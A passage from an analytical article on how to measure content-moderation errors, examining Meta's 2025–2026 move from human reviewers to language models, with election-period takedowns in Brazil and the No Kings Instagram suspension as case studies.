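Pinterest keeps enforcement separate from measurement. Its enforcement classifiers influence which posts enter the sample but don't label them, and the labelling model's answers never lead to a removal. People also check a random part of each sample. Dobi and colleagues are particularly suspicious of sudden rises in prevalence, because when violations are rare, a labeller's errors usually push the figure up. But steady figures need checking too, because a labeller that fails to recognise a new kind of abuse won't show a rise.

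Reviewers should check posts blind, without knowing what either model decided, because they may go along with a confident "violation" label. Staff could mix removed and untouched posts in random order, have two people label each one separately, and only then compare their labels with the models'.

A blind check would quickly expose shared mistakes among removals. In the example, both models classify 4,900 removals a day as correct, of which 400 are wrong, so a blind sample of 300 would contain about 25 mistakes. Among posts left up, the shared mistakes are 400 in nearly a million, so a blind sample of 10,000 would contain only about four. A platform is more likely to find these if it adds posts that users reported or that a very different model flagged, but it can't use the extra posts to estimate a rate unless it knows how likely each was to be chosen. A blind check of practical size can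 therefore reveal inflated precision much more easily than inflated recall.

### What an average can conceal

Suppose a platform has 5,000 violations a day, 4,750 in English and 250 in Tamil, and its system catches 92% of the English ones and 40% of the Tamil ones. Overall recall is 89%, which looks fine even though the system misses most of the violations in Tamil.

In Tonneau and colleagues' audit, the gap between types of violation was just as wide. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, but hate speech was not clearly more likely to disappear. A single removal rate for all violations would have hidden these differences. A single rate for all languages would also hide the differences that the researchers found when they simulated human review. In that simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most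 of the engagement with German hate speech, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result.

Average precision can mislead when comparing groups because it depends on how common violations are. In *HateDay*, the best detector's average precision was 42.9% for tweets from India and 9.1% for tweets from Kenya. But hate speech made up 1.7% of the Indian tweets and 0.2% of the Kenyan ones, so the detector's average precision was about 25 times that of random ranking for India and 45 times for Kenya. It would be hard to conclude from these figures alone that the detector was worse at recognizing hate speech in Kenyan tweets. False-positive rates and recall at the same threshold would give a fairer comparison, because neither depends directly on how common violations are.

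Wrongful removals should also be broken down by the group a post mentions, since detectors have treated harmless sentences about gay people differently from the same sentences about straight people. Errors in enforcing community rules should be reported for each community, because an average across Reddit would mostly reflect the largest subreddits and the most common rules, such as those against abuse.

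The same prevalence can result from widespread or concentrated exposure. A prevalence of 0.05% could mean that everyone sees one violation in every 2,000 views, or that 1% of users, who account for 1% of views, see one in every 20 and nobody else sees any. Ofcom noted in 2023 that published figures gave little insight into differences between age groups and countries, and that some experts wanted data on whether exposure was concentrated in small groups. Dobi and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of daily users who saw at least one violation.

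Pinterest can produce many breakdowns from one sample because it stores where each sampled post's views came from, but the breakdowns don't add evidence. If a sample covering 20 languages contains 50 missed violations, some languages will have one or none. To measure recall in Tamil as precisely as in English, staff would have to find about as many Tamil misses as English ones, which means sampling Tamil posts separately and at a much higher rate.

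### The figures outsiders need

For each major rule and language, a platform could let outsiders judge both errors by publishing the following every six months, with sample sizes and confidence intervals for the estimates:

- how many posts users published and how many the platform removed;
- the precision of those removals;
- the estimated number of violations left up, and the share of all views that went to violations;
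- how often blind human reviewers disagreed with each other and with the labels behind these estimates;
- the results of relabelling an older sample whenever the rules or the labelling method change.

The first three items are enough to calculate the rest. With *N* posts, *R* removals, precision *P* and *M* missed violations,

recall = *RP* / (*RP* + *M*)

false-positive rate = *R*(1 − *P*) / (*N* − *RP* − *M*)

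For the million posts, these measures give 90% and 0.05%. Demotions and account bans would need their own measures, since a company can be more careful with one penalty than another.

Exact counts matter because precision can't be calculated from rounded limits. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put removals at less than 1% of all content, and the company puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1%. Those figures are consistent with a precision of 50%, 90% or 99%. Pinterest keeps the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, so outsiders can study its method but can't tell how much abuse its users see.

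Tracking changes over time requires the older sample. In 2025, Meta reported an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram that it attributed to better measurement, not to more views of nudity. It later attributed another apparent rise partly to better training for reviewers. Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders could not check them. Tian and colleagues describe how Pinterest's experts relabel the same posts after a policy change so that staff can see which posts became forbidden and which became permitted. If a platform published that comparison for a random sample, readers could separate the effect of a new rule from a change in what people post. A platform could also measure the effect of a new labelling model by running it on last year's sample before using it on this year's.

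## What the large platforms' figures and failures show

Meta cut back on automated removals on Facebook and Instagram in 2025, and in 2026 it began giving human reviewers' work to language models. It published figures on its mistakes throughout, so readers can check its claims against them, but it chose which figures to publish.

### Fewer removals, then fewer reviewers

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day. It estimated that one or two in ten of these removals might be mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, blamed these mistakes on the use of automated systems to look for every kind of violation.

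In January 2025, Meta relaxed some of its rules and changed how it enforced the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how staff turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information and raised the thresholds for removal. Meta also required several layers of review before removing some posts. By the end of March, the number of mistakes in the United States had halved. Meta also acted on less content across a range of policies and restored fewer posts on appeal.

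Meta's enforcement mistakes probably fell mostly because it removed less. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, an aggregator's summary of Meta's report for the third quarter of 2025, gives a fall of more than 90% in weekly mistakes worldwide since January. But the share of removals that were wrong had only gone from between 10% and 20% to about 10%, at best a halving. Since the number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by that share, removals must have fallen by at least 80%, unless the figures cover different kinds of action. A platform that removes so much less will make fewer mistakes even if its systems are no better at interpreting posts, and it will usually leave more violations up.

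Language models played a small part in this first change. In early 2025, Meta was training them on its rules and reported that they were starting to outperform human reviewers in some policy areas. It also let them remove posts from review queues when they were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. This saves reviewers' time, but a violation that the model wrongly clears may never reach a person. Precision doesn't capture such mistakes, because the posts stay up. In a test later that year, Meta found that the newest models outperformed both its existing automation and its reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities, a common trick among scammers.

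In March 2026, in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on the outside companies that supply reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta built these systems on large language models. Meta gave several early test results:

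- The systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which a review team had caught.
- They caught twice as much sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%.
- One system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

Most of these results concern fraud, where an odd web address or an unusually low price can reveal the offender. They are weak evidence about satire or insults, where a model has to work out what somebody meant. The first result also doesn't include how many genuine messages the system blocked.

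The change then went faster than "the next few years" suggests. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a *Financial Times* report that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. Meta's goal was at least 90% automation for some categories of violation by the end of the year. (The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the same report, dates the replacement to 2025, before the announcement.)

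Review requests are only part of all moderation. Suppose that software settles 95 of every 100 cases by itself and sends the other five to people. If language models take over half of these requests, people still decide two or three cases in every 100, and if the models take over 90%, people decide one in 200. The change is small as a share of all cases, but it affects cases that usually go to people because they are difficult for the software.

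Meta says that people still make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account, write the policies and check the models' performance. According to the *Financial Times* report, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so they may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes.

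### Precision and prevalence during the change

The table combines figures from Meta's successive reports. The prevalence column gives the share of Facebook views that were of violent and graphic content, and the last column gives Meta's explanation for each change.

| Period | Precision | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 80–90% (rough estimate) | 0.06–0.07% | |
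| First quarter of 2025 | Not given | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Mistake rate "consistent", apart from a bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 91% on Facebook, about 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the news |

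On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from about 13% to 8% between the third quarter of 2025 and the end of June 2026, while on Facebook it hardly changed. Meta doesn't attribute either result to language models. Overall precision did not fall sharply while the models were taking over reviewers' work, but the figures combine decisions by language models, older classifiers and people, so one group could have become less accurate while another improved.

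A brief surge in wrongful removals may barely change a quarterly average. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled wrongful removals for what the company called "a very brief period". Meta did not give the length or the cause. Particle.news puts wrongful removals in the previous quarter at over 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than half a million a day combined. If the bug doubled that rate for three days, it would have caused about 1.7 million extra wrongful removals but raised the quarter's total by only 3%.

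The prevalence of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026. Meta changed how it measured prevalence during that period, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to its more cautious enforcement. The rise in 2026 was also about the same size on Instagram (from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%) as on Facebook. Meta attributes the rise to events in the news, which would affect both platforms, but so would a new way of measuring.

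The drop in nudity on Facebook is the clearest success that Meta credits to language models. Nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after Meta used the models to close gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had planned to start using AI tools to measure prevalence in the same report, so part of the apparent drop could come from images that both enforcement and measurement missed.

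That probably explains only part of the fall. Meta reported no similar fall on Instagram, and the same report recorded a rise in violent content, so the new tools did not lower every figure. Meta could settle the question by applying the new labelling method to its sample from late 2025.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta defends the change mainly by comparing its new systems with humans. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's November statement to the *Guardian* that, in its latest tests, the new systems on average "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations.

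The meaning of "13% fewer mistakes" depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose human reviewers judge 10,000 posts, 2,000 of which break the rules. They catch 1,600 of the violations and wrongly remove 200 permitted posts. A model that finds 10% more violations catches 1,760. The table shows how many permitted posts the model would wrongly remove under three readings of the phrase.

| What fell by 13% | Wrongful removals | Precision |
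|---|---|---|
| (Human reviewers, for comparison) | 200 | 88.9% |
| The number of wrongful removals | 174 | 91.0% |
| The share of removals that were wrong | 188 | 90.3% |
| Wrongful removals and missed violations added together | 282 | 86.2% |

Under the last reading, the model wrongly removes 41% more posts than people do but makes fewer mistakes in total because it misses fewer violations. Meta's wording suggests one of the other readings, but the company could settle the question by publishing the counts.

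A difference between 174 and 200 wrongful removals could easily be due to chance if the model and the reviewers judged separate samples of this size. Meta's statement doesn't include the sample size, the margin of error, or the policies and languages the tests covered.

It is also unclear which people the models outperformed. Meta says that before deployment it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. The models may have outperformed these reviewers, or Meta may have used the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers when scoring both the models and ordinary reviewers. Outperforming a tired contractor who has a few seconds for each post would be a much smaller achievement than outperforming an expert.

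The 13% average almost certainly covers large differences between policies. In the early tests on sexual solicitation, the models made over 60% fewer mistakes and found twice as many violations. If the average includes that result, other areas must be below 13%, and in some of them the models could be worse than people. Those areas would be better left to human reviewers, but outsiders can't identify them.

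The same two figures appear in accounts of the *Financial Times* report from June, around the time Meta was switching from Gemini to Muse Spark. Either the "latest" tests in November gave the same results or Meta was repeating old ones, so readers can't know which model the figures describe.

### What employees describe

Several Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a much less favourable account. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). According to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), employees thought the automated tools handled nuance badly, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. One told the *Guardian* that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who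 can help with a complicated case.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) reports that the *Guardian* article described Meta's system as a mixture of language models and older algorithms that is opaque even to the company's staff. One employee thought AI gave the company "plausible deniability" for controversial decisions, and one said Meta was cutting both contractors and the full-time employees who handle harder cases.

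An employee's warning that faster systems can make mistakes at a greater scale is compatible with Meta's 13% figure. If a model makes 13% fewer mistakes per post than a person but reviews 15% more posts, it makes about as many mistakes in total. If it reviews twice as many posts, it makes 74% more. But the model may also find violations in posts that nobody would otherwise have reviewed.

The employees are unnamed, and they have reason to dislike the models that replaced their colleagues. But they are well placed to notice failures that don't show up in an average, and parts of their account match other evidence. Employees quoted in the *Financial Times* report had already complained in June that the models removed or hid harmless posts. heise online reports a further complaint, which Meta rejects, that the company lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. The cuts to contractors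 also fit Meta's plan to rely less on outside vendors. The employees could not supply an error rate from before or after the cuts.

Outside counts don't supply one either. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. Some of the increase could be because more people know where to report takedowns. Bot Mutiny points out that the *Guardian* article doesn't give the number of the 657 that involved AI. Meta attributes most of the takedowns in Brazil to court orders or electoral rules.

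Another reason to use models is to protect human reviewers. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who observes that moderating the worst material traumatises people but not machines. Meta also says that repetitive reviews of graphic content suit AI. A model that was only as accurate as human reviewers on such material might still be worth using.

### Two election campaigns in October 2026

The employees thought AI moderation had contributed to sudden takedowns during political events. Two cases from October 2026 test that idea, and in both, several systems failed or came under suspicion.

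In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on 25 October. On 10 October, Wallace reports, Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta's algorithms and AI restrictions favoured Bolsonaro, and alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also gave examples of comments that called Bolsonaro a future prisoner ("futuro presidiário") but were automatically mistranslated as "future president". The opinion piece *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) describes further allegations of account bans and reduced reach that seemed to affect Lula's side more.

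Meta denied bias in its treatment of Lula's accounts and blamed technical errors. Morales (2026), in *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*, reports that the company attributed about 70% of the measures on the accounts to court orders. Meta admitted a one-hour shutdown of advertising and a fault in view counts. The Oversight Board also found that Meta had enforced its fraud policies too strictly against Lula's advertising accounts, and thought a team of expert reviewers should have handled the matter.

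On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later, unsatisfied with Meta's first response, it gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that Meta had still not fully explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and claimed that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the election. When Wallace wrote on 3 November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

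The prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined the explanation of technical faults. But a technical fault could still explain the difference, since a fraud detector could react to how one campaign buys advertisements without anyone at Meta intending to hurt it. A system with a higher false-positive rate for one candidate is unfair whatever the cause. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. The court would need to exclude the measures that followed court orders and compare how often Meta wrongly restricted similar posts and advertisements from each side to learn whether its systems were responsible.

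The second case had a more definite cause. On 17 October, during a national day of protest, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition for about 90 minutes, and administrators could not get back in for several hours. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he said that a tool using Claude, Anthropic's language model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid bursts, and that Meta's network-security systems had flagged it as a bot (quoted in Torff, 2026, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*).

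The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) reports that the tool read about four times as fast as a person. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) also reports that this reading set off the security system. If that is right, a language model was involved only because it operated the tool, and the security system suspended the account because of the pattern of requests, not anything the coalition had posted. A model that understood protest slogans perfectly would therefore not have prevented the mistake. Reading speed will become a less reliable sign of an attack as more organisations use AI tools to follow social media.

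The next table separates the two cases by cause, along with a Florida Senate candidate's page that Meta also blamed automation for taking down.

| What happened | Known or reported cause | Did a language model judge the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about Bolsonaro came out with the wrong meaning | Automatic translation | No, this was not a moderation decision |
| Most measures on Lula's accounts | Court orders, according to Meta | No, according to Meta |
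| Meta restricted Lula's advertising accounts | Overly strict enforcement of fraud policies | Unknown |
| Lula's advertising stopped for an hour, and view counts were wrong | Technical faults, according to Meta | Unknown for the shutdown, no for the view counts |
| Some of Lula's posts were hard to share, according to the campaign | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta suspended the No Kings account | Network security, according to Meta | No, according to Meta |
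| Posts about No Kings and early voting seemed suppressed, according to users | Unknown | Unknown |
| The Florida candidate's page went down | Automation, according to Meta | Unknown |

These cases are better evidence that Meta lacked safeguards around its automation than that a language model misread a political post, which none of them clearly shows. The Oversight Board said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error. It asked why the coalition was not in cross-check, a programme that ensures human review before Meta penalises important accounts. Including the coalition would have helped only if cross-check also restrains the network-security systems.

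The speed of review also matters. Meta promised the Brazilian campaigns a review within two hours for their advertising accounts, but a review that took two hours could have come after the No Kings account was already restored. When an account is central to a one-day event, somebody has to check the penalty before it takes effect.

Precision figures could not have revealed these failures. The No Kings suspension would count as one of half a million mistakes that day, if it counted at all, because Meta's precision measure covers only action against violations of its Community Standards, and not yet all of that action. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish measures of how successful its election work is. In October 2026 the Board was still waiting for them, and Meta was still citing figures such as the number of accounts it had removed.

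### What other platforms' figures add

Other companies use language models differently, so their results don't directly confirm or refute Meta's. The studies by staff at TikTok and Pinterest, described earlier, are the closest comparisons that the companies themselves have published.

| Platform | What the language model does | Figures on errors | Who produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Decides cases that used to go to reviewers | Precision of removals, prevalence by type of violation | Meta |
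| TikTok livestreams | Trains small models that check the streams | Share of violations caught at a chosen precision, change in views | Staff at TikTok and its parent company, and others |
| Pinterest | Labels samples of posts to measure prevalence | Accuracy of the measuring method, but not the prevalence of sensitive violations | Pinterest's staff |

TikTok's 90% precision and Meta's 91% measure different things. Meta's figure covers actual removals by all the systems it measured. TikTok's is the precision staff chose when setting the threshold for one livestream classifier, which caught only 47% of violations in tests at that threshold. Meta doesn't publish the share of violations its systems catch, so they could be catching nearly all of them or missing half. TikTok's comparison of users with and without its system is more useful for judging how many violations a system catches. Meta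 could test its language models in the same way by keeping one group of users under the old review process.

Pinterest also measures prevalence with a language model, but keeps that model separate from enforcement. Meta hasn't said whether it does the same, which makes the fall in nudity on Facebook harder to interpret.

Reddit has given no error rates for its Rules Hub. The error rates for Bluesky come from outside researchers, who could read its posts and compare them with its labels. No outsider has made a similar check of Meta's new systems. Meta's own tests and samples are the basis for the claims that precision held steady during the change, that language models reduced nudity on Facebook and that they beat human reviewers. Meta also supplied the explanation of the No Kings suspension and the figure of 70% for court orders in Brazil. The employees' complaints and the *Financial Times*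 report come from other people, but they also concern Meta. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that Wallace cites, found in October that platforms in general disclose little about how their automated systems work or are tested. It called relying mainly on such systems during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".
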